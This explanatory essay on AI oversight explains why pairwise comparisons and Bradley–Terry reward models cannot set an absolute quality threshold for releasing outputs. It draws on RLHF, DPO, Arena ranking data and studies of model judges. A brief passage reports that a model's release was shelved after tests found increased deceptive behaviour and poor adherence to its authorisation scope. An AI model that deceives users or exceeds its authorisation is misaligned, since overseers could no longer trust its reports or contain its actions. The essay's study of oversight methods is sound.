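# Relative preference and absolute quality standards in AI oversight

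## What a comparison tells an overseer, and what an absolute judgment tells

AI oversight means checking what AI models produce and deciding what to do with it. People, and increasingly models working for them, do this by ranking outputs against each other and by judging single outputs against a standard. Developers who train language models on human preferences mostly collect rankings, but deciding whether to use an output or release a model requires a standard.

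Suppose a nurse asks a language model how much of a drug to give a small child. The safe dose is 300 milligrams, but the model drafts two answers that both misplace the decimal point and give the dose as 3,000. Draft A gives the dose in its first line, explains how often to repeat it and lists the warning signs to watch for. Draft B doesn't give the dose until its third paragraph and contradicts itself about the timing. A judge asked which draft is better would correctly pick A, even though either draft could kill the child.

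(One might object that a clear wrong dose is more dangerous than a muddled one, since the nurse is likelier to follow it. Anyone bothered by this can raise the dose in draft B to 4,000 milligrams, so that A is also the less harmful of the two. The judge is still right, and A is still dangerous.)

Knowing which draft is better doesn't tell the overseer whether either is acceptable. If A is better than B, both drafts may be fit to use, only A may be, or neither may be. Judging each draft separately shows which are acceptable, but doesn't always rank them. If A passes and B fails, the overseer also knows that A is better. If both fail, the overseer knows to show the nurse neither, but doesn't know which is worse.

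Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, find the same gap in developers' training data. Researchers often treat the response an annotator chose as desirable, but the choice shows only that the annotator preferred that response to the alternative.

### Judges, standards and forced choices

A judge is a person or model that evaluates another model's outputs. Models now often serve as judges, both for benchmarking and for producing training signals. A weaker judge is less capable at the task than the models it evaluates, so the same reviewer can be a weaker judge of a model's proofs and a strong judge of its poems. Some judges are too weak to use. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers with a known winner. On the harder chat questions, it scored below 50%, the score expected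 from guessing.

A comparison is a judgment of which of two or more outputs is better, and a comparison of two is called pairwise. An absolute judgment, also called pointwise in the technical literature, is a score or a pass/fail verdict on one output against a stated standard. An output is acceptable if it meets the standard required for use, regardless of the alternatives. The pass mark is the lowest score that counts as acceptable.

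*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models with preferences, gives a five-point scale for rating single answers. A 5 is excellent, meaning correct and notably helpful, a 3 is "acceptable, but nothing special", and a 1 is incorrect or unhelpful. The natural pass mark is 3, and both drug answers get a 1, however well draft A reads. The book also gives a five-point scale for comparisons, which runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Both scales record a whole number from 1 to 5, so the two kinds of data can look identical in a spreadsheet, even though a 1 on the comparison scale means that draft A is much better than draft B.

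In a forced choice, the judge must name a winner and may not reject all the candidates. Some early work on language models, including Anthropic's, used an eight-point comparison scale, which has no midpoint, so the annotator has to lean one way. Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, offers a tie. A tie lets the judge avoid naming a winner, but it doesn't let the judge reject both answers. Two equally well-written answers that recommend a lethal dose would tie, and so would two excellent answers.

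### Where each kind of judgment does its work

The largest use of comparisons is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect people's preferences between its answers, and then adjust the model to produce the kind of answers people preferred. It is impractical for people to review every answer during that last stage, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number that stands in for the judge's preferences. The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer at the end.

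Developers also use reward models after training to choose among outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N outputs for the same request, the reward model or another judge ranks them, and the user receives the top one. The drug-dose case is best-of-N sampling with N = 2, and the nurse gets draft A.

A judge that only compares pairs can choose one of N answers without scoring them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a procedure that shuffles the answers, compares the first two, and then compares the current winner with each remaining answer in turn. Sixteen answers take fifteen comparisons. The procedure always returns a winner, however good or bad the answers are, which is useful when software has to return an answer.

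Developers also use best-of-N to build preference data. They often sample N answers, take the best as the preferred one, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the rest. A larger N makes the preferred answer better in absolute terms, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) argues that the quality of the data also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

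Comparisons can also rank whole models. Arena compiles its visitors' choices into a league table that shows which models are ahead of others.

Deciding whether an answer goes to a nurse, or whether a model goes to the public, by contrast, requires an absolute judgment. OpenAI made one in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in some respects; for instance, it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. The same tests found more deceptive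 behaviour than in the earlier model, so comparing the two on deception would also have raised concern. But the reason Jain gave was that the model fell short of a required standard, and its improvements elsewhere did not lower that standard.

Absolute judgments are also used in training, mainly where somebody can check the answer. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers individually labelled correct or incorrect and estimate the probability that an answer is correct. An ordinary reward model does not estimate this probability, even if every training pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, because it still learns from the contrast within each pair.

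### How comparisons become scores

The step from "A beat B" to a number goes through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance that one output is preferred to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Suppose a reward model scores draft A at 2.0 and draft B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a judge will prefer A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

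Training finds the reward model scores that best predict a set of recorded choices. For each recorded pair, it applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual winner. If the model gave A a probability of about 0.82 and the judge picked A, the penalty is about 0.20. If the judge picked B, the penalty is about 1.70, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to give high scores to the kind of answer that wins.

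This procedure doesn't require any of the answers to be good. Lambert notes that every answer in a comparison may be incorrect and that a model can still learn from the data if the labels are sound. In the example, the 82% is a reasonable prediction even though both drafts are dangerous. The 2.0 also means nothing on its own, because the scores have no fixed zero point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a score as the probability that an answer is correct.

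### Why comparisons became the usual training signal

Developers who want good outputs still collect comparisons, which can't distinguish good from less bad. This practice goes back to early work on learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which looked better. People could also mark the clips as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them, and the team discarded the pairs they couldn't compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The team used the answers to fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, then trained the agent against it. Because people sometimes slip even when one clip is plainly better, the team assumed that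 raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of a rater choosing either clip at 95%. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had written a formula for.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the team asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. The paper reports this as the team's experience and doesn't measure it. The team did run an experiment in which a program that knew the true reward, instead of a human, supplied either comparisons or exact scores. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that exact scores were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The paper therefore gave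 decent evidence that comparisons are good material for training a reward model on some tasks, and a plausible report that they are easier for people, which many readers will recognise from marking essays.

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, wrote in a blog post, Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, that to rate an action by itself he would need to know what the system is capable of and what else it might have done, and that he often had no absolute sense of how good an option was. A rater who gives scores must also be sensitive enough to score a slightly better output slightly higher, yet steady enough to give the same score to the same quality next week. Comparing outputs doesn't require the rater to express small differences as scores or to keep scores consistent over time. Christiano thought comparisons were especially promising early in training, when all the outputs would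 be "pretty bad".

When every output is bad, a scorer gives them all the lowest score, and the model in training gets no signal about how to improve. A comparison still identifies the less bad output, so it can guide training at any level of quality. But it doesn't help an overseer decide whether to approve an output, because the verdict takes the same form whether both outputs are excellent or both are lethal.

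The post also offers a partial reply to the drug-dose case. Christiano wrote that he would basically be happy with an AI's behaviour if training continued until the system produced only outputs that no available alternative would reliably beat. A system trained to that point would give neither A nor B, because a draft with the right dose would beat both. But this works only if the model can produce the draft with 300 milligrams in it and the judge can tell that 300 is right. If the model can't produce that draft, the best one available is still dangerous. A judge who doesn't know the dose may reject the right draft for a better-written wrong one. The standard that comparison sets therefore depends on the quality of the alternatives and the judge, and in oversight neither is guaranteed to be good.

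How much this matters in practice depends on several questions that the drug case can't settle. One is whether a large enough collection of comparisons could yield a pass mark. Another is what human and model judges do when every candidate is wrong or unsafe and the form still requires them to pick a winner. A third is what a model learns from pairs in which both answers are bad. The 2017 argument for comparisons was about people watching simulated robots, so it leaves open whether comparing is also easier than grading for a judge weaker than the model it oversees, and whether seeing two answers side by side ever misleads such a judge. Possible remedies include letting the judge reject every candidate, or adding a pass/fail check that an output must clear however well it ranks. Both require absolute judgment, so the overseer still has to decide where to put the pass mark when the judge who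 applies it makes mistakes.

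## Why comparisons alone cannot set a pass mark

Comparisons determine the gaps between a reward model's scores but not their overall level, because adding the same number to every score leaves the gaps unchanged. An overseer who trains a reward model on comparisons alone, however many, therefore can't rely on a score cutoff to decide which answers to release.

### Shifting every score changes nothing

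Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference of their scores. Take a request x, pick any number c(x), and add it to the score of every answer to x. The number can be different for each request. For two answers A and B to the same request, the new difference is

(score A + c(x)) − (score B + c(x)) = score A − score B

The constant cancels, so the predicted probability stays the same. The training penalty for a recorded choice depends only on that probability, so neither the penalty nor its total over the dataset changes. Zhao (2026) proves this as a proposition in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, and concludes that a reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt.

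Suppose three reward models score the two drug-dose drafts as follows, and the overseer puts the pass mark at 0.

| Scores of A and B | Predicted chance that a judge prefers A | Penalty if the judge picks A | Verdict with a pass mark of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 0.13 | both pass |
| 1 and −1 | 88% | 0.13 | only A passes |
| −8 and −10 | 88% | 0.13 | both fail |

The three models fit any set of comparisons between these drafts equally well, yet each gives a different one of the three possible verdicts. Training on comparisons therefore can't distinguish between them. Some reward models end in a layer that adds the same number to every score. That number cancels in every comparison, so the comparison loss never changes it. It keeps its starting value unless some other part of training changes it.

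Methods that skip the reward model have the same limitation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons. Its implicit score for an answer depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write that answer than the starting model was. In Zhao's derivation, the underlying reward equals this score plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hard to compute, and DPO is practical because the term cancels within each pair. But without it, the implicit score doesn't give the absolute level of the reward.

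Software that reports scores needs a zero point. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which scores software agents' attempts at a task, re-centres the scores after every step of the fit because its later calculations use only their relative values. Under either convention, zero is the average score of the answers the judge compared. If all of those answers recommend a fatal dose and some are better written than others, at least one fatal answer gets a positive score.

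### More data, margins, ties and other prompts

More comparisons make the estimated gaps between scores more precise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes Arena data with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. That is ample for estimating the models' scores, but only up to an additive constant. The paper also proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimates from neural network reward models approach the true reward up to a constant. More comparisons don't determine the constant because it cancels in the term that each one adds to the loss.

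Developers can also train the reward model to score the winner above the loser by at least a set margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the ways to mitigate the weaknesses of Bradley–Terry reward models. If the margin is 1.5, scores of 2 and 0 satisfy it, and so do −8 and −10. Asking annotators how much better the winner is has the same limitation, since a well-written fatal answer can be much better than a garbled one. The guide also lists reward centring, which subtracts a running average from each score. This sets a level, but the level is the average score of recent answers, so it moves as they get better or worse.

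Ties don't set a level either. The plain formula doesn't cover them, but *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals, counts each tie as half a win for each side. A tie pulls two scores together but gives no reason to put them both at 5 rather than both at −5. The paper still sets the level by convention. It uses positive "strengths" whose ratios give the odds of winning. Doubling every strength would leave those ratios unchanged, so the paper rescales the strengths at each step to sum to 1.

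Comparisons across prompts achieve more. Developers normally have judges compare two answers to the same request. This leaves a separate free constant for every request, so a 3 for a dosage answer and a 3 for a poem have no common meaning. Sun and colleagues point out that nothing in the theory requires the requests to match. A developer could ask whether draft A is a better answer to the nurse's question than a certain poem is to its own request. The prediction then depends on

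(score A + c(dosage)) − (score of poem + c(poem))

and the constants cancel only if they are equal. With enough of these comparisons to connect all the requests, directly or through a chain, a single constant remains for the whole dataset. The scores are then comparable between requests, which is a real gain for anyone who wants one pass mark for all of them. But adding 10 to every score everywhere still changes no prediction, so there is still no zero.

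Sun and colleagues recommended cross-prompt comparison for a different reason: it should produce more accurate labels. They assume that annotators are more likely to pick the better answer when the gap in quality is larger. In one example, the quality of answers to a request follows a bell curve, and annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. If the variance in quality is four times as large, they label 77.8% correctly. Answers to different requests tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same one, so mixing requests should help. The argument assumes that accuracy depends only on the gap, so comparing a dosage answer with a poem would be no harder than comparing two poems that differ as much in quality. That seems doubtful for human annotators.

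The same paper studies an alternative with a fixed zero. Instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss, it labels every winner 1 and every loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single answer. Adding 10 to every score would ruin the predictions. But a score of 0 means an even chance of winning against a random opponent from the data, so a fatal answer that beats most other fatal answers scores above 0.

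### One answer of known quality is enough

Setting the pass mark requires a fact from outside the comparisons. Suppose a pharmacist writes a third answer to the nurse, R, which gives the correct 300 milligrams and only just meets the standard for use. Judges who can recognise the right dose compare R with the two drafts, and the fitted scores are 4 for R, 2 for A and 0 for B. The pass mark is therefore 4, and both drafts fail. If the fitted scores had been −6, −8 and −10, the pass mark would be −6, and both drafts would still fail. Adding a constant to every score moves the pass mark by the same amount, so the choice of constant doesn't affect which drafts pass.

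R has to sit exactly at the standard for this to settle every case. If the pharmacist knows only that R is acceptable, answers that score at least as high as R pass, but the status of lower-scoring answers remains open. An answer known to be unacceptable helps from the other side, since anything that scores no higher than it fails. (All of this assumes that the scores put the answers in the right order.)

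If cross-prompt comparisons link the requests, one such answer can serve for all of them; otherwise each request needs its own. The fixed point can be a reference answer like R or an extra option that lets the judge reject every candidate, but either way somebody has to make an absolute judgment.

### The gaps can depend on which answers were compared

A pass mark set relative to a known answer is reliable only if the gaps between scores are reliable. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) show that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, those gaps depend on which answers the developers sampled for comparison.

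Preferences fit the formula when their odds are consistent with each other. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people prefer answer Y to X by odds of 9 to 1, Y to Z by 4.5 to 1, and Z to X by 2 to 1. Since 4.5 × 2 = 9, a single set of scores reproduces all three. In general, according to the paper, exact scores exist if and only if the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every cycle of answers.

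Groups of people can easily violate this condition. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three answers:

- the first prefers C to A and A to B
- the second prefers B to C and C to A
- the third prefers A to B and B to C

Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, so the fitted scores cannot match all three majorities. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the sample. If the developers change the mix of answers, the win rates change, and so do the scores.

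If judges see all three pairs equally often, every answer wins half its comparisons and all three get the same score. If each pair containing C is instead twice as common as the pair of A and B, B wins 5/9 of its comparisons, because it is often compared with C and usually wins, while A wins only 4/9. The best fit then gives B a score of about 0.17, C a score of 0 and A a score of about −0.17. B now outscores A, although two-thirds of the group prefer A to B.

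Suppose we also know that C is just acceptable, so its score is the pass mark. The table shows what happens when pairs containing one of the answers are twice as common as the remaining pair.

| Most frequently compared answer | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C (pass mark) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | A and B pass |
| A | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | A and B fail |
| B | 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 | A and B pass |
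| C | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | only B passes |

The three people hold the same opinions in every row. Only the sampling differs.

This matters most when developers alternate between training a model and collecting new comparisons of its answers. Each round changes the mix of answers, and Munos and colleagues note that developers must then relearn the reward model completely. A pass mark from the previous round may no longer mean the same thing, even if the annotators and the known answer haven't changed. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts which one a randomly chosen person would prefer. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its predictions don't depend on how the answers were sampled. But it doesn't score answers individually, so an overseer has no score to compare with a pass mark.

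### Raw scores may track quality anyway

Someone who works with reward models might object that this is too pessimistic. The same network scores answers to every request, and it starts out as a language model that has already learned a good deal about which answers are correct or clear. The features that make an answer win on one request often make answers win on others, so the easiest way for the network to fit the comparisons may be to give good answers high scores everywhere. A developer who plots raw scores against known correctness may well find a strong relationship. Sun and colleagues' theory gives this some support, since it treats the reward as one function of a numerical representation of request and answer, which lets comparisons on some requests inform the scores on others.

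This is a good reason to expect that raw scores often carry some information about absolute quality, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. Two networks get the same penalty as long as their score gaps within each request match, even if one network's scores track quality across requests and the other's drift by several points from request to request. Whether a particular reward model can support a pass mark depends on its starting point and its data, so developers have to measure it.

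The usual test of a reward model can't measure this. Developers check how often it scores the winner above the loser in comparisons kept out of training, and adding c(x) to the scores doesn't change that accuracy either. To detect the problem, developers need answers to many different requests, and someone must check whether each answer is acceptable. Developers can then see whether any single score separates the acceptable answers from the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* advises adding a calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities, before using a reward model for safety gating. Fitting that layer to the probability that an answer is acceptable also requires checked answers.

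A good result may not last, either. Zhao describes annotators who prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns that longer answers tend to win, which is true of its training answers. A language model trained against it then writes needlessly long answers, which get high scores without being better. The developer would have to repeat the measurement on the new answers.

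A close fit to the comparisons also does not show that the scores measure quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers judges who systematically favor familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent that preference exactly, and it becomes part of the fitted reward. When the preference outweighs the difference in quality that the judge noticed, the worse answer gets the higher score.

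### When every candidate passes

Pass/fail judgments have the opposite weakness. If a model writes sixteen answers for the nurse and all are fit to use, sixteen passes won't help the overseer choose the clearest one, but comparing the answers would.

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) gives a precise statistical version of this. A statistician sees numbers drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and wants to find its centre, θ. Each number comes with a label, "good" if the curve's height at that number exceeds a threshold and "bad" otherwise. In one example, the numbers all lie between −1 and 1, θ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and the threshold is so low that every number is good. The labels would then be the same for every possible θ, so they give no information about θ beyond what the numbers provide.

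Comparisons do help here. The better of two numbers is the one nearer to θ, where the curve is higher, so each comparison shows which side of their midpoint θ is on. If 0.6 beats −0.2, θ is above 0.2. If 0.1 then beats 0.7, θ is below 0.4. With n comparisons, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Without comparisons, the standard estimate picks the θ that makes the numbers most probable, and its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 100 with comparisons, but only about 10 without them.

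Comparisons alone cannot set a pass mark because it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. For the same reason, they rank answers equally well wherever the pass mark lies, even when it is so high that every answer is bad.

Jourdan and Flammarion also give a case where pass/fail labels are more informative than comparisons. In an exponential distribution, smaller numbers are more probable whatever the unknown parameter is, so the winner of every comparison is known in advance and provides no information about the parameter. The cut-off between good and bad numbers does depend on the parameter, so pass/fail labels help to estimate it. Neither kind of judgment is always more informative, at least in this idealised setting, where the labels contain no errors.

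An overseer who has pass/fail labels can infer some comparisons without asking a judge, since every answer that passed is better than every answer that failed. Jourdan and Flammarion use these comparisons to estimate θ when they don't know the threshold. Inferring them requires at least one pass and one failure, so an overseer with sixteen acceptable answers still has to ask a judge which is best.

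## What judges do when every candidate is wrong or unsafe

A judge who thinks both answers are bad can say so only if the form has an option for it. Some large collections of human comparisons include this option, so they give a rough idea of how often every candidate fails. They also show that developers often delete these verdicts or count them as ties.

### How often both answers fail

The clearest figure comes from 2023. *Llama 2* describes how Meta trained a family of language models that it has since replaced. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and chose one. They could mark their choice as "negligibly better/ unsure", but they couldn't decline to choose. For safety comparisons, Meta also recorded which responses were safe. Both were safe in 47% of the pairs, only the preferred one was safe in 18%, and both were unsafe in 35%. So in 82%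 of the pairs, the responses were either both safe or both unsafe, and the annotator's choice gave no information about where the line between safe and unsafe was.

The 35% doesn't carry over to ordinary use. Meta told these annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad behaviour, and current models may resist the same prompts much better. The clustering of failures is more likely to carry over. Meta's figures imply that 44% of all the responses were unsafe. If the two responses in a pair had failed independently, both would have been unsafe in about 19% of pairs, not 35%. A prompt that gets an unsafe response from one version of a model evidently tends to get one from another version too, so an overseer who draws a second answer in the hope of a better one will be disappointed more often than the overall failure rate suggests. (Meta left out the pairs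 in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and this exaggerates the clustering. But even if those pairs had been as common as the reverse case, both responses would have been unsafe in about 30% of pairs, against an expected 20%.)

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) gave annotators six options for saying which response was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The guidelines illustrate it with the question of what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. An annotator forced to choose could still have justified picking 10 pm, because it is two hours closer to the right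 answer.

The guidelines reserve rejecting both responses for egregious failures. If both responses miss some of the instructions to the same degree, but one has no other flaws, the annotator should prefer that one. Pairs without an acceptable answer can therefore stay in the data as ordinary preferences. Annotators rejected the worst pairs, and the team excluded those ratings. The paper doesn't report how common these rejections were, only that fewer than 10% of the pairs had fewer than three usable ratings because annotators had skipped the task or rejected both responses.

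*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the option to reject both responses for a successor dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the team removed every pair that even one of them had rejected. Removing these pairs is sensible because the Bradley–Terry loss requires a preferred response. Letting a single objection count also makes sense for hard questions, where perhaps only one annotator in five knows the answer. But people who use the published pairs can't find out how often both responses failed, or on which kinds of request.

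### Rejections that count as ties

Arena voters can pick either model as the winner, call a tie, or click a button for "both are bad." LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists these four results and accompanies a release of about 140,000 conversations, with votes from April to July 2025. The post doesn't include the share of "both are bad" votes, but anyone can count them in the released file.

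At least one version of the ranking code treated "both are bad" the same as a tie. In ehalit's undated discussion thread *Human level representation?*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a participant quotes code that gives each model 0.5 for either result. This fits *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), in which Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues report that the method Arena's developers published in 2024 counted a tie as half a win for each side.

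Under this rule, the lower-rated model gains points when a voter rejects both answers. The Elo update changes a model's rating by K × (result − expected result), where K sets the size of the steps. If models rated 1,200 and 1,000 meet, the expected result for the lower-rated one is about 0.24. With K at 32 and a result of 0.5, it gains about 8 points for an answer the voter called bad, and the higher-rated model loses the same number.

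Votes that reject both answers can't lower all the models' scores together. The ranking measures only differences between models, so LMArena sets the scale by holding one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. If voters rejected both answers in every comparison and each rejection counted as half a win for each model, every model would score 1,114, the same as if every vote were a tie between excellent answers.

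It's less clear how the ranking works now. LMArena's post lists ties and rejections separately in the data but doesn't explain how each affects the scores. AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the dataset hosted at Stanford, codes a tie as 0.5 and "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. This is closer to what the voter meant, but an analyst who treated every 0 as an ordinary loss would wrongly credit the other model with a win when the voter had rejected both answers.

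Someone in the Hugging Face thread proposed counting "both are bad" as a loss to a hypothetical perfect AI, which would have its own place in the ranking. This would preserve the voter's meaning, but some other vote, such as "both are good", would have to count as a win against the perfect AI. Otherwise the perfect AI would win every match, and a competitor that never loses has no finite Bradley–Terry score.

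Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival to Arena's ranking that lets users distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. They choose the left response, the right response, "both good" or "both bad". If neither response wins, the conversation continues from the response of the model they were already talking to, so a rejected answer can stay in use. On Arena's newer interface, a user who rejects both answers can continue with a new pair of models, each of which receives one of the rejected answers as context.

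### What a draw usually means

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each one from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates for draws but still predicted them, overall accuracy rose by a relative 0.5–3%, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. So a draw seems to contain little information about whether two models are equally good.

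The team then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the similarity of the two models' ratings had little effect. This fits poorly with the standard statistical treatments of ties, in which a tie becomes more likely as two scores get closer. Ameli and colleagues also found that these treatments had errors of more than 10% on ties in Arena data, and that the fit improved greatly once the tendency to tie could differ from one AI model to another.

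Tang and colleagues suggest that both models succeed when a question is very easy. That plausibly explains many draws, but the study puts all draws in one category, so it can't show how many were rejections. If a large share of draws came from questions that both models failed, the hardest questions should also have produced extra draws, but the study found no significant excess there. This is only weak evidence that joint failures are rare. A visitor who doesn't know the answer to a hard question may not notice that both responses are wrong and will pick the one that reads better, which Arena records as a win.

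### Picking a winner without much to go on

Model judges also pick winners between answers that they score almost equally. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions with two answers each. Each judge compared the two answers 50 times, in random order, and also scored each answer by itself 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, the mean scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges still named winners, but on an average question, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most frequent verdict.

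Most of this instability came from about half of the questions. On 14 of them the judges almost never changed their verdicts, while on the other 15 an average of 23.6% of verdicts differed from the most frequent one. On one reasoning question, 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts did, so its most frequent verdict came up in only 22 of 50 trials. A share below half is possible only because the judges could also declare a tie, although the paper describes its comparisons as forced choices.

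The score gaps are weaker evidence than they look for the paper's conclusion that comparing amplifies differences in quality that don't exist. Yagubyan's significance test shows that neither set of answers scored reliably higher across all 29 questions, but a judge could still have a steady preference for the first answer on some questions and for the second on others. The scores for one answer vary from trial to trial by about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12, and a gap of 0.36 on a single question could well be real. Comparisons can also pick up differences that are too small for a five-point scale. NVIDIA's human annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated each response before comparing the two, and they still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

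The changes of verdict are better evidence, because a single verdict can't be worth much if the judge picks a different winner when shown the same two answers again. Setting the judges' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, reduced the average share of dissenting verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining verdicts weren't necessarily right, since a judge can make the same choice every time without a good reason.

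Yagubyan deliberately used pairs in which both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so the study is only indirect evidence about pairs in which both are bad. Verdicts would probably be similarly unstable when two answers contain the same mistake and are otherwise alike, with both scores near the bottom of the scale. In the drug-dose example, both drafts deserve the lowest score, but draft A is so much better organised that a competent judge would probably choose it in all 50 trials. An overseer can therefore treat an unstable verdict as a sign that two answers are close, but has no reason to think either answer is acceptable just because the verdict is stable.

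Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of consistency in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had model judges compare every pair in both orders. In the harder half of the test, where all six answers came from one model, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. Having the judges write their own criteria first reduced the inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1%. The test needs no answer key, so it is easy to run on any set of questions. But the same caution applies, because a judge that always preferred the more fluent answer, right or wrong, would do very well on it.

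### Tests with one good answer in every pair

Benchmarks that have an answer key usually guarantee that one of the answers is good. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. According to Wang and colleagues, the pairs set a good response against a bad one, a great one against a good one, a refusal of an unsafe request against compliance, or a correct solution against an incorrect one. LLMBar, a test of model judges, includes adversarial pairs in which one response is correct and the other is wrong but superficially attractive. In debate experiments, too, two models often argue for different answers to a question, exactly one of which is correct, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them.

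This design lets researchers mark the judge's choice as right or wrong, which suits studies of whether debate helps a judge find the truth. But it also lets the judge succeed by elimination. Suppose the nurse must choose between 300 and 3,000 milligrams and knows that one of the doses is right. If she recognises that 3,000 is far too much, she can infer that 300 is correct without knowing the proper dose. Now suppose the choice is between 3,000 and 4,000, and she recognises only that 4,000 is too much. The same reasoning leads her to give 3,000. When every pair is guaranteed to contain a right answer, a judge's accuracy doesn't show how often the judge recognised the right answer and how often the judge only ruled out the wrong one.

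Higher accuracy on such mixed pairs, with one safe and one unsafe response, can also do little to raise the share of all pairs in which a judge picks a safe response. In a set of pairs with the proportions in *Llama 2*, both responses are safe in 47%, only one is safe in 18%, and neither is safe in 35%. A judge that is right on 90% of the mixed pairs will pick a safe response in about 63% of all pairs (47% plus nine-tenths of 18%). A judge that guessed would reach 56% and a perfect one 65%, so going from chance to perfection on the mixed pairs would add only nine percentage points. When both responses are unsafe, even a perfect judge picks an unsafe one. If the winner always goes to the user, each of these picks is a false acceptance, meaning that an unacceptable output passes. Ordinary requests will have other proportions, but the ceiling is always the share of pairs that contain at least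 one acceptable answer.

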